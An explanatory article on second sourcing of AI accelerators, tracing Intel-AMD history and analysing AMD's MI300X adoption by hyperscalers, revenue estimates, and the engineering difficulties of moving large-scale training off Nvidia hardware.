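# Second sourcing of AI accelerators: AMD, in-house chips and the limits of alternatives to Nvidia

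## What does second sourcing mean for AI chips?

In electronics, a second source is another company that supplies a part one company originally developed. The practice dates from a time when several factories could make the same chip. For artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the term is used more loosely to mean another supplier whose chip has a different design but can do the same work as one from Nvidia, the American company that sells most AI chips. The buyers are mainly hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle), and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

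### Accelerators, memory and software

An accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of this is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying long rows of numbers together and adding up the products. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary processor, or CPU, works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which used the same kind of parallel arithmetic to draw pictures. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which did not develop from GPUs, is built around a grid of multipliers that numbers move through in step.

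Training is the process that makes a model. The accelerators run a batch of text through the network, compare its predictions with the real text, work out which small change to each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) would reduce the error, make the changes, and start on the next batch. A large run repeats these steps for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators. Each handles a different piece of the work, and at every step they have to combine their results, an exchange called collective communication, before any can continue. One slow or faulty chip can therefore hold up all the others.

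Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses only as many chips as it takes to hold the model, and separate copies of the model need not communicate. An operator can therefore move a tenth of its inference to an unfamiliar chip and leave the rest where it is. A training run is much harder to divide this way.

To generate each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. This is why accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. The memory's capacity limits the size of the model that fits on one chip, and its speed limits how fast the chip can generate an answer. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A chip that reads 5 terabytes a second needs 28 milliseconds to read all the parameters once, so a single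 user can get at most about 36 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators make better use of the chip by generating tokens for many users in each pass.

When a model is too large for one chip, the operator splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results many times for every token. The accelerators that share the fastest links form a scale-up domain and can work almost as one large chip. Servers of the H100 generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, usually held eight accelerators. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one cabinet, and AMD's competing cabinet, Helios, also has 72.

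Programs use the hardware through a software platform. Nvidia released its platform, CUDA, in 2007, and AMD released ROCm in 2016. Each includes compilers and a large stock of kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and engineers tune it to one kind of chip. Most AI researchers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which selects kernels for them, and never write one themselves.

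### IBM, Intel and AMD

The semiconductor industry learned second sourcing from the US military. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008), the former Intel executive Jack Carsten recalled that almost all of the business was military when he entered it in 1965, and that several firms would commonly bid to supply the same circuit. Computer makers adopted the practice in the 1970s, and their purchasing departments often required a chip to have multiple suppliers before it could be designed into a machine. Price was one reason, but a second supplier also evened out shortages, since early chips were unreliable and neither buyers nor factories could forecast their quantities. Ted Jenkins, another Intel veteran, thought that availability and reliability usually mattered more to military buyers than price did.

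Chipmakers accepted second sourcing with less enthusiasm. Carsten described their aim as collecting "paper sources", companies that would publish a data sheet for the part but never manage to ship it.

A real second source supplied a chip that the buyer could use in place of the original. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial* (1994), from a later lawsuit between Intel and AMD, describes two ways to make such a chip. In a technology transfer, the original maker handed over a magnetic tape with the detailed design, which the second company used to produce masks, the stencils for printing a circuit onto silicon. In reverse engineering, the second company took the chip apart and designed a functional equivalent with little or no help, which often took a long time. Customers for the 8085, a 1976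 Intel processor, wanted suppliers that used exactly the same masks, so Intel transferred its technology to competitors. About a dozen companies around the world, some with Intel's help and some without, made 8085s that fitted the same socket and ran the same programs.

IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer in 1980 and announced the machine in August 1981. The chip was the 8088, a version of Intel's 8086, and Intel had no working second source for that family. Mostek, a Texas company, had agreed to be one but switched to Motorola's rival 68000 processor in late 1980. Siemens and Fujitsu had also agreed, but neither could build the 8086 even with Intel's help. IBM's purchasing department wanted a domestic second source that could ship chips.

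The Intel executives disagree about when IBM made this demand. Carsten remembered that IBM made it a condition for going into production and kept a competing 68000 design in reserve. Dave House, who later ran Intel's microprocessor business, remembered that IBM's purchasing staff did not control the design team in Florida. In his account, they applied the pressure only once the computer was selling well. The resulting contract dates from 1982, which fits House's version better, though talks could have started earlier.

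Intel turned to AMD as a second source. AMD had made the 8085 and was by then advertising processors from Zilog, another Intel competitor. Under the 1982 agreement, AMD obtained the 8086 for cash and royalties. The two companies planned to swap designs for later products, using a formula that valued each design by its complexity. Intel's lawyer Tom Dunlap explained that Intel hoped more computer makers would adopt a processor family with two suppliers, giving Intel a smaller share of a much larger market. In 1983 Intel also let IBM become its own second source by making Intel processors for its own computers, on condition that IBM bought a certain proportion of its needs from Intel.

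The exchange with AMD soon broke down. Intel's engineers thought the peripheral chips AMD offered were too large and too expensive, and Jenkins's group said it would not put them into production even if they were free. AMD saw this as prejudice against outside designs. When the 386 processor came out in October 1985, Intel kept the design to itself. IBM, busy with its own version of the older 286, did not insist on a second supplier, and Intel reassured its customers by making the 386 in two of its own factories. An arbitrator ruled in 1990 that the agreement did not entitle AMD to the 386, but that Intel had breached its duty of good faith. AMD turned to reverse engineering. The court found that AMD's later 486 chips contained a bit-for-bit copy of Intel's microcode, the program inside a processor that controls its operations.

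So IBM's leverage lasted only as long as Intel needed a second source to win orders, but software compatibility survived. As House pointed out, AMD's modern processors run the same programs as Intel's, even though they no longer fit the sockets on Intel's circuit boards and a computer maker has to design a separate board for them.

### A second supplier with a different chip

No other company makes Nvidia's accelerators under licence. AMD GPUs and TPUs each have their own instructions, so a program compiled for CUDA will run on neither. A PyTorch model may need few changes, because PyTorch code describes operations without tying them to a chip. But the buyer still needs good kernels for every operation the model uses and has to check that the new chip's results agree with the old one's. It must often divide the model differently across chips, because the memory and links are different. Its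 staff also have to learn how the new machines fail, and the cabinets may need different cooling and networking.

All this takes engineers months, and most of the work comes before the buyer gets a useful result. In 1980, a computer maker that ran short of Intel's 8085 could order the same part from another supplier and put it in the same board. A buyer of accelerators can switch that easily only if it has already maintained its software on two kinds of chip. Suppliers are trying to reduce this work. In October 2026, Google introduced TorchTPU, software for running PyTorch programs on TPUs. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) presented it as an attack on Nvidia's position.

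### What buyers hope to gain

Price is the obvious motive for second sourcing, and the district court said that a second source gives purchasers competition on price and performance. A buyer can also negotiate by threatening to switch to an alternative it barely uses, although the seller will take the threat less seriously if it knows how long switching would take.

In the recent deals, getting enough chips looks at least as important. OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs was part of an effort to add computing power quickly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The military once wanted two suppliers for a similar reason, but the second sources of the 1970s had their own factories. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading accelerators, and on the same few makers of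 HBM, so another design adds to a buyer's supply only if its designer can secure a share of those inputs. Nvidia reserves a great deal of them. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to the summary of its November 2026 filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

A second design protects against problems with the first. In 2024 Nvidia had to correct a flaw in its Blackwell generation that lowered the yield of working chips, and volume production slipped by some months. A customer that had also ordered another kind of accelerator could install that in the meantime, provided the customer's software was ready.

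The last motive mattered little when second sources made identical chips. A company that runs one type of model in enormous volume may want a chip that suits this work and leaves out what it doesn't need. Meta, for instance, ranks posts and advertisements for billions of people, a task that depends heavily on memory and needs less arithmetic than a large language model does. A company in this position wants the second chip because its design is different, even though that difference makes switching expensive.

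### Three routes away from Nvidia

A buyer can go to another merchant supplier, a company that designs chips for sale to anyone. For large GPU orders this means AMD, which calls its accelerators Instinct. The current model is the MI455X, which AMD sells in the Helios cabinet. AMD began shipping it in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running the first cabinets, chief executive Lisa Su told analysts (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). All five also buy from Nvidia.

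A company with enough demand can instead design a chip for its own use, usually with a partner such as Broadcom or Marvell that turns the design into something TSMC can make. The main in-house chips in late 2026 are these:

- Google's TPU, in its eighth generation, comes in one version for training (8t) and one for inference (8i).
- Amazon's Trainium handles both kinds of work in Amazon Web Services, which in early December 2026 unveiled a system for faster inference, according to The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip*.
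- Microsoft's Maia 200, which the company introduced in January 2026, is a chip for inference.
- Meta's MTIA started with ranking and recommendation, and Meta has since added versions for generative models.
- OpenAI has designed its first accelerator with Broadcom, and has picked AMD's CPUs to run alongside it.

The remaining route is to rent or buy a chip that a rival cloud company designed for itself. Until recently, renting was the only option, and a customer who wanted Google's TPUs had to run its programs in Google's cloud. By July 2026 Google was also selling the hardware (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). TPUs are now in Meta's own data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*), and Oracle's cloud will offer them in 2027, according to *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range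 of compute* (Hale, 2026).

The AI developers, which compete with Google's own models, have gone furthest along this route. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing as tying roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. OpenAI's purchase is far less definite. The Information based *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* on one unnamed source and could not learn the financial terms.

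Amazon plans to follow Google by selling its Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The routes are therefore becoming harder to tell apart. A TPU is an in-house chip for Google but a competitor's chip for OpenAI. It is also becoming a merchant chip, with demand from nearly 100 customers, a figure that EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) attributes to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

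### Nvidia's size

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer. The companies with the most advanced chip programmes of their own are therefore still, as a group, Nvidia's largest source of revenue.

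AMD's data-centre revenue in its third quarter was $8.5 billion, according to Kovar's report, a record for the company but less than a twelfth of Nvidia's. That figure includes AMD's server CPUs, which sold very well, so AMD is further behind Nvidia in accelerators than the totals suggest. Amazon's custom-chip business, which also includes CPUs, had an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion in October 2026, according to EconoTimes, or a little over $6 billion a quarter. Revenue is a poor measure of in-house chips, because a TPU that Google installs for its own models replaces a purchase from another company without producing any chip sales. Estimates of market share have to count such chips in some other way.

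## How much were AMD's MI300 chips really used?

AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, when Nvidia could not make its H100 fast enough to meet demand. By the best available estimates, customers bought more than 300,000 of the new chips over the following year. Meta and Microsoft bought most of them and used them mainly for inference. The MI300X gave AMD its first billions of dollars from AI accelerators, but AMD sold only about one for every eight Nvidia chips of the same generation. Amazon and Google decided not to offer the MI300X in their clouds.

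### The advantage in memory

AMD (2023) announced the MI300X with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a peak bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read that memory, of 5.3 terabytes (TB) a second. Nvidia's H100 had 80 GB and 3.35 TB a second. AMD's lead in arithmetic was smaller. In another release the same day, AMD (2023) listed a theoretical peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a third more than the H100's 989 trillion, and the ratio was the same at 8 bits. Getting near such a peak depends on well-tuned kernels, and Nvidia's software was more mature. Buyers could count on the extra memory from the first day because capacity needs no tuning.

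The MI300X's extra memory let a single eight-chip server hold all of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Eight MI300X chips have 1,536 GB of memory. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, so an operator using them needs two servers, joined by a network slower than the links inside each server.

An operator can avoid this by rounding each parameter to 8 bits, usually with little loss of quality. The model then needs 405 GB and fits on eight H100s, with 235 GB to spare. It also runs faster, because the chips have less to read for each token. Eight H100s can read the 8-bit model once in about 15 milliseconds, whereas eight MI300X chips need 19 milliseconds for the 16-bit version. The same rounding cuts the AMD server's time to just under 10 milliseconds, so AMD still leads in bandwidth, but its server is no longer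 the only one that can hold the model.

The spare memory is still useful for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far while a model answers a request. For Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 68 GB for a conversation of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens. With 8-bit parameters, the H100 server has room for three such conversations at once and the MI300X server for sixteen. The difference matters much less for short chats, since either server can hold hundreds of them.

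AMD's own launch test used BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters. Eight MI300X chips produced up to 1.6 times as many tokens a second as eight H100s, almost exactly the ratio of their memory bandwidths. AMD chose the number of simultaneous requests that suited each machine best.

Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, also has enough memory to run the 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bits in one server. Each chip has 141 GB, so eight hold 1,128 GB. The MI300X's clearest advantage was over the H100, which Nvidia was already replacing by the time Meta released the model.

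### Stages of adoption

A company that AMD names as a customer may have done little more than appear at a launch event, or it may have moved a large service onto the chip. These are the main stages:

- **Announced.** The company has said publicly that it will use or support the chip.
- **Offered for rent.** A cloud company's customers can order a server with the chip in it. A few racks are enough for this.
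- **Bought in quantity.** The company has taken delivery of tens of thousands of chips.
- **Serving production traffic.** The chips answer requests from real users.
- **Training large models.** The company trusts the chips with a run that takes weeks on thousands of them.
- **Chosen by default.** Engineers put new work on the chip unless they have a reason to put it elsewhere.

A buyer can skip a stage, as Meta did by not renting out its chips. But there is less evidence for the later stages, because companies like to announce partnerships and seldom publish how they divide their work between suppliers. In June 2025 AMD said in an announcement carried by IT-Online that seven of the ten largest model builders and AI companies were running production workloads on its accelerators. A company with one small model on AMD hardware counts the same as Meta in that figure.

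The main evidence on purchases is a set of 2024 estimates by Omdia, a technology consultancy, reported in a Financial Times story that the NZ Herald carried. Omdia bases its estimates on companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information. The research group Epoch AI uses them in its count of who owns AI chips but considers them informative rather than firm. It treats the shares for Meta and Microsoft as high-end estimates because Omdia attributed about 80% of MI300X purchases to two companies, an unusually high share, and broke down sales among only four large customers.

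### Microsoft

Shortly before AMD's launch event, Microsoft announced that it would rent out the MI300X through Azure virtual machines, which are servers or parts of servers. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 96,000 MI300 chips in 2024, along with 485,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. AMD therefore supplied about one in six of the accelerators Microsoft bought from the two companies that year. AMD's share of Microsoft's whole fleet was lower, because Microsoft had already bought Hopper chips in 2023.

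At an AMD event in October 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the MI300X was performing well on Azure and GPT workloads, according to AMD (2024). AMD also listed ChatGPT among the services the chips were helping to run for millions of users a day. So the MI300X had reached production at Microsoft within a year of its launch, on some of the most heavily used models in the world.

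Neither company disclosed what share of ChatGPT's requests ran on AMD chips, and it could have been small or substantial. The purchase figures aren't enough to work it out, because Microsoft also used its Nvidia chips to train models and serve other Azure customers.

### Meta

Meta said at the December 2023 launch that it would add the MI300X to its data centres for inference. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 173,000 MI300 chips and 224,000 Nvidia Hoppers in 2024, which would give AMD 44% of the combined total. AMD's share would be about half if the chips were weighted by peak arithmetic throughput.

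Meta's plans suggest a lower figure. Epoch AI points out that in January 2024 Meta said it intended to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. Meta never confirmed whether it did. If it bought them all, AMD's share by number of chips falls to about a third. Even so, Meta relied on AMD more than any other hyperscaler did.

The best-known claim about the MI300X also concerns Meta. AMD announced in October 2024 that the chip was serving "all live traffic on Llama 405B". According to The Stack, AMD's Lisa Su said at the event that this traffic ran exclusively on the MI300X. Both statements come from AMD, but there is no good reason to doubt the claim, because AMD attributed the information to Meta, whose technical leaders took part in the event, and Meta could easily have corrected it.

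However, the claim covers only the requests that Meta itself was answering with one of its models. It doesn't cover the model's training or its use by other companies, which could run it on hardware of their choice because Meta had published the parameters. The 1.5 million AMD processors that Su mentioned at the same event are CPUs, not accelerators.

A rough calculation suggests that the 405-billion-parameter model can't account for all the chips. If Omdia is right, Meta had enough of them by the end of 2024 to fill about 21,600 eight-chip servers. Oracle tested an 8-bit version of the model on one such server and got 1,993 tokens a second with short prompts and short answers, and 316 a second with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. At those speeds, Meta's servers could have produced between 590 billion and 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or 70 to 470 for every person on Earth. Even allowing for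 servers that sit idle between peaks in traffic, one model seems unlikely to have needed that much capacity in 2024.

Meta must have run other work on many of the chips, still had many waiting to be installed in data centres, or bought fewer than Omdia estimated. The first explanation fits AMD's statement in June 2025, reported by IT-Online, that Meta had broadly deployed the MI300X for inference with its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models.

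Meta probably went further than the others because it runs its own models for its own products. Its engineers could tune the software for a few models and use the result on thousands of identical servers. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest openly available model when it came out, so it suited a chip with a lot of memory. For this model, Meta had reached the last stage on the list, with AMD as the standard choice, even though it still bought more chips from Nvidia.

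### Oracle

Oracle mainly bought the MI300X to rent it out. It announced its plans at the December 2023 launch, and in September 2024 AMD (2024) reported that servers with eight of the chips were available in Oracle's cloud. AMD named one customer, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses and was using the servers for both inference and training.

The announcement also gave a much larger number, 16,384, as the most MI300X chips a customer could connect in one cluster. AMD called this the highest limit of any cloud provider. Constellation Research's *With Oracle Cloud win, AMD MI300X gains traction as Nvidia counterweight* (2024) and other news reports repeated the figure. It is a limit of the network design and doesn't show how many chips Oracle had installed or how many customers wanted to rent. Oracle could have published the same number with a few hundred chips installed, or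 with 100,000 spread over many smaller clusters.

Omdia's estimates are better evidence of what Oracle bought. According to Epoch AI, they put Oracle's share of 2024 MI300X sales at just over 10%, or roughly 35,000 chips. Oracle also bought 125,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, so AMD supplied a little over a fifth of its new accelerators, a higher share than at Microsoft. Less is known about how the chips were used, because Oracle's cloud customers ran the workloads. AMD listed Uber and PayPal among the companies that benefited from its products in Oracle's cloud, but those products included CPUs and network processors as well as accelerators, so the list doesn't show that either company rented an MI300X.

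### Amazon and Google

Amazon considered the MI300 early but never offered it. In June 2023 an Amazon Web Services executive told Reuters that the company was considering the chip but had not decided, as the Cyprus Mail (2023) reported. AMD had no flagship customer to announce at that point, and its share price fell.

Later that year, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had all ordered MI300 chips, in varying quantities. If the report was right, the Amazon and Google orders may have been for testing, since Epoch AI knows of no major purchase by either company.

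In December 2024, Gadi Hutt, a director at Amazon's chip design subsidiary Annapurna Labs, told Business Insider that Amazon followed customer demand and would deploy AMD's accelerators if customers strongly indicated they needed them. Tom's Hardware's *Weak demand prevents Amazon from deploying AMD's Instinct AI accelerators* (2024) attributed the lack of interest to software. AMD's chip cost less than an H100, but many developers did not want to leave CUDA. An AMD representative replied that the report "was not accurate" and that AMD was working with Amazon and its customers on AI, but did not say which part was wrong.

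Hutt had a conflict of interest, because Annapurna designs Trainium, which competes with AMD for the same customers, and every MI300X in Amazon's data centres would have taken space and power that Trainium could use. Still, the explanation is plausible. Meta could assign its own engineers to move a service to AMD, whereas a cloud company has to persuade thousands of customers to do that work themselves. Amazon could also already offer its own chip to customers who wanted something cheaper than Nvidia, without paying AMD's profit margin.

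Google was in a similar position with its TPU. Epoch AI reports that Google also considered offering AMD's accelerators but dropped the idea after weak customer demand. However, AMD said in its October 2024 announcement that technical leaders from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and others had discussed how they were running models on its accelerators. Google evidently used some itself, but there is no sign that it bought many.

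The table shows how far each company had gone by the end of 2024. The numbers come from Omdia, except Oracle's AMD figure, which is worked out from its share of sales.

| Buyer | MI300 chips, 2024 | Nvidia Hopper chips, 2024 | Stage reached with AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 173,000 | 224,000 | Production traffic; default for Llama 405B |
| Microsoft | 96,000 | 485,000 | Production traffic, including GPT models |
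| Oracle | about 35,000 | 125,000 | Bought in quantity and offered for rent |
| Amazon | no major purchase known | 196,000 | Considered |
| Google | no major purchase known | 169,000 | Announced some use; not offered for rent |

The table includes no large-scale training. Smaller companies trained models on the MI300X, but AMD describes Meta and Microsoft using it for inference.

### Checking the counts against AMD's revenue

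AMD's sales grew much faster than it had expected. In late 2023 the company forecast more than $2 billion of data-centre GPU revenue for 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. By April 2024 the forecast was $4 billion, and in July chief executive Lisa Su raised it to $4.5 billion after a quarter with more than $1 billion of MI300 sales, Data Center Dynamics reported. AMD reported "more than $5 billion" in its full-year results.

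The $5 billion figure can be used to check Omdia's estimates. Meta's 173,000 chips were about 50% of Omdia's total and Microsoft's 96,000 about 30%, so the total must have been between 320,000 and 346,000. Dividing $5 billion by those numbers gives a simple average of $14,500 to $15,600 a chip. That is at the top of, or just above, the $10,000 to $15,000 price range Epoch AI uses for the MI300X in its model of chip sales. Epoch AI based its range on press and analyst reports, including one that Microsoft paid about $10,000 a chip.

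Part of the gap exists because AMD's revenue also included the MI300A, a related chip that combines a CPU and a GPU and is mostly for scientific computing. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took about 44,500 of them, most in 2024. Epoch AI estimates their price at $6,000 to $7,500 each, or about $300 million in all. Without them, the average for the MI300X falls to between $13,600 and $14,700.

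That is still high if Microsoft paid only $10,000. The other buyers would then have paid $15,000 or more on average, even though the largest of them, Meta, bought more chips than Microsoft and should have had at least as much bargaining power. Microsoft may have paid more than analysts thought, or AMD may have sold more chips than Omdia counted. At an average price of $12,000, the same revenue would mean about 390,000 chips.

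Epoch AI's estimate of MI300X sales closely matches Omdia's total. The match offers only limited support, because Epoch AI starts from the same $5 billion and the same uncertain prices, but it does rule out large errors. AMD can't have sold a million of these chips in 2024, and it is unlikely to have sold as few as 200,000.

Nvidia's lead over AMD was larger in revenue than in chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, roughly eight for every MI300X. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related software, excluding networking, was $102 billion in the financial year to January 2025, about twenty times AMD's accelerator revenue. Nvidia charged much more for each chip and also sold other products, including complete servers.

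### The MI325X and MI350 series

A repeat order is better evidence about the product than a first order, which may only show that the buyer couldn't get enough Nvidia chips. By the time a buyer reorders, it has adapted its software and knows how often the machines fail.

AMD had two follow-up products for 2025. The MI325X was the same processor with more and faster memory, and its peak arithmetic was unchanged, as the specifications in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* show. The MI350 series, which AMD launched in June 2025, was a new design. Its faster model, the MI355X, has 288 GB of memory and supports arithmetic with 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. Over the same period Nvidia caught up in bandwidth and closed part of the gap in capacity:

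| Chip | On sale from | Memory | Bandwidth | Memory of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | late 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 640 GB |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 1,536 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,128 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,536 GB |
| AMD MI325X | early 2025 | 256 GB | 6 TB/s | 2,048 GB |
| AMD MI355X | mid-2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,304 GB |

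AMD introduced the MI325X in October 2024 as a competitor to the H200. It said the chip was faster at inference with Meta's Llama models and equally fast at training on eight chips, according to Constellation Research's *AMD launches next-gen Instinct AI accelerators, 5th gen EPYC* (2024). But by the time customers could buy it in volume, Nvidia was selling the B200, which reads its memory a third faster. Epoch AI describes demand for the MI325X as unexpectedly weak and thinks hyperscalers could get it for as little as $10,000, no more than the older MI300X.

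Epoch AI estimates that AMD's accelerator revenue fell from about $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Weak demand was only one reason. Another was that in April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the MI308X, the version AMD made for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. AMD does not report accelerator sales separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason contributed to the fall.

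The MI350 series did better. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's accelerator revenue recovered to around $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from the new chips, at $22,000 to $30,000 each.

Oracle is the clearest repeat customer. According to TechRadar's *AMD signs huge multi-billion dollar deal with Oracle*, Oracle announced plans for a cluster of 30,000 MI355X chips before they were on sale. In October 2025, AMD (2025) said that Oracle would be the first hyperscaler to deploy the chip. A report by the market research firm IDC (2025), which AMD published on its website, mentioned Oracle's plans for clusters with more than 131,000 GPUs. That is over four times the number in the reported deal but, like the previous year's figure of 16,384, it is not evidence of what Oracle bought.

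At the prices Epoch AI gives, 30,000 MI355X chips would cost between $750 million and $900 million. Even if AMD had delivered all of them in the third quarter of 2025, they would not account for all of that quarter's accelerator revenue, so other customers must have bought the new series too.

Meta and Microsoft are the obvious candidates to have bought AMD's MI350 series, but their public statements did not confirm orders. In October 2024, Microsoft was planning to use the chips, and in June 2025, Meta said it was excited about their computing power and performance for the money. Epoch AI is fairly confident that the two companies remained AMD's largest accelerator customers in 2025. However, it extrapolated each customer's share from Omdia's figures for 2024, and its estimate of Meta's share ranges from 30% to 60%. It is therefore uncertain whether either company bought as heavily as in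 2024. Both stayed with AMD and were among the first customers for its next product, the Helios cabinet, in 2026.

More memory on each chip also mattered less than it had in 2023, because Nvidia was by then selling most of its Blackwell chips in cabinets that joined 72 of them in one scale-up domain. With B200 chips, such a cabinet has nearly 14 TB of memory, six times as much as a server with eight MI355X chips. A model too large for eight Nvidia chips therefore no longer had to run over a slow network. AMD had no comparable cabinet until Helios.

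For 2025 as a whole, AMD's accelerator revenue stayed roughly level relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that AMD earned between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion from accelerators over the first three quarters. Nvidia's computing revenue from February to October was $111 billion. AMD's revenue was thus 3% to 5% of Nvidia's, no higher than in the MI300X's first full year.

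## Why is large-scale training hard to move to another chip?

Meta began running inference on AMD's MI300X in 2024, but it did not train production models at scale on an AMD chip until the MI350X, a lower-power version of the MI355X. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and AMD, describes the engineering behind that step. Most of the models moved to AMD chips rank posts and advertisements. When the paper was written, AMD chips could run more than 60% of Meta's production model types, weighted by resource use. Training took longer to move than inference because it needs software that inference does not use, and because each chip must wait for all the others at every step.

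### Framework code, compilers and kernels

A model's framework code, usually written in PyTorch, is the easiest part to move because it isn't tied to one chip. AMD's build of PyTorch accepts the device name "cuda", so many scripts start without changes. CUDA code that a team has written itself for speed is harder to move. AMD's hipify tool translates it into HIP, AMD's closely related language, and most programs then run, but often slowly. For example, Nvidia's GPUs execute threads in groups of 32, while AMD's chips up to the MI355X use groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave half of each group idle. There is no such shortcut for Google's or Amazon's chips, so a team has to rewrite those kernels in another language.

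Inference needs less custom code than training. Many operators serve their models with vLLM or SGLang, open-source programs that AMD's engineers already help maintain. A training team usually has its own code for loading data, splitting the model across chips and saving progress, much of it built up over years on Nvidia hardware.

The compiler turns the framework's operations into instructions for the chip. It also chooses which operations to fuse into a single kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, chooses them using rules of thumb that engineers refined on Nvidia GPUs. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the rules for AMD and cut total kernel time by 3% to 4% on two test models. The compiled kernels for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, still ran about 30% slower than on Nvidia's B200. An inference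 team can work around a weak compiler by tuning its few finished models by hand. Researchers run orders of magnitude more training trials before they settle on a model, too many to tune by hand.

Kernels, the programs that run on the chip, take the most work to move. To multiply two large matrices, a chip divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one of its processing units. If there are 20 tiles and 8 units, the work takes three rounds, and half the units are idle in the last one. The best tile size therefore depends on the shape of the matrices and the design of the chip, and one of Meta's recommendation models can contain thousands of different shapes. AMD's library used to look up the best tile size in a table of past measurements. Zhang and colleagues replaced the table with a formula that estimates the time for each tile size from the chip's cache sizes and memory speed.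 The calculation takes microseconds, and the resulting tile sizes reach 93% of the speed that exhaustive testing would find. Matrix multiplications still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200, although the two chips have almost the same peak speed at 16 bits.

Some kernels run slowly on the MI350X because its hardware is split into eight compute dies, each with its own cache. When thousands of threads add to the same number in memory, the dies have to coordinate every addition, and kernels that do this a lot can run more than ten times slower than on the B200. Programmers can avoid this by having each block of threads compute its own total first and add it to the shared number once, which in one case cut the number of shared additions from about a million to a thousand. The problem is common in training because many examples contribute to the correction of the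 same parameter, whereas inference only reads the parameters.

Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, which works out those corrections, and for the optimiser, which applies them. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model on MI300X chips at Zyphra, an AI company, with help from IBM and AMD. A direct port of Nvidia's kernel for normalisation, a small step that every layer repeats, performed poorly, so the team wrote its own. The team also wrote several kernels for its optimiser.

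### Communication between chips

Even when kernels run well on each chip, the chips still have to exchange results. Nvidia's library for this collective communication is NCCL, and AMD's is RCCL. At the start of Meta's project, RCCL was half as fast as NCCL. One cause was a protocol that sent data in 128-byte pieces, each of which spanned two of AMD's 64-byte cache lines. The engineers switched to 64-byte packets, each with 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag that marks its arrival. This change alone doubled the speed of two common collective operations, and together with other changes it brought RCCL to within 10% to 15% of NCCL.

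The two libraries offer similar commands but can't exchange data with each other. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on eight Nvidia H200s and eight AMD MI325Xs together. Their runs often hung until they had debugged new software to carry data between the two groups. They also put some of the model's layers on the AMD chips and the rest on the Nvidia chips, which kept the heaviest exchanges among chips of the same make and let data cross at only one point. A buyer with 50,000 chips from each supplier therefore can't easily use all 100,000 as one training cluster, though it can spread inference requests over all of them.

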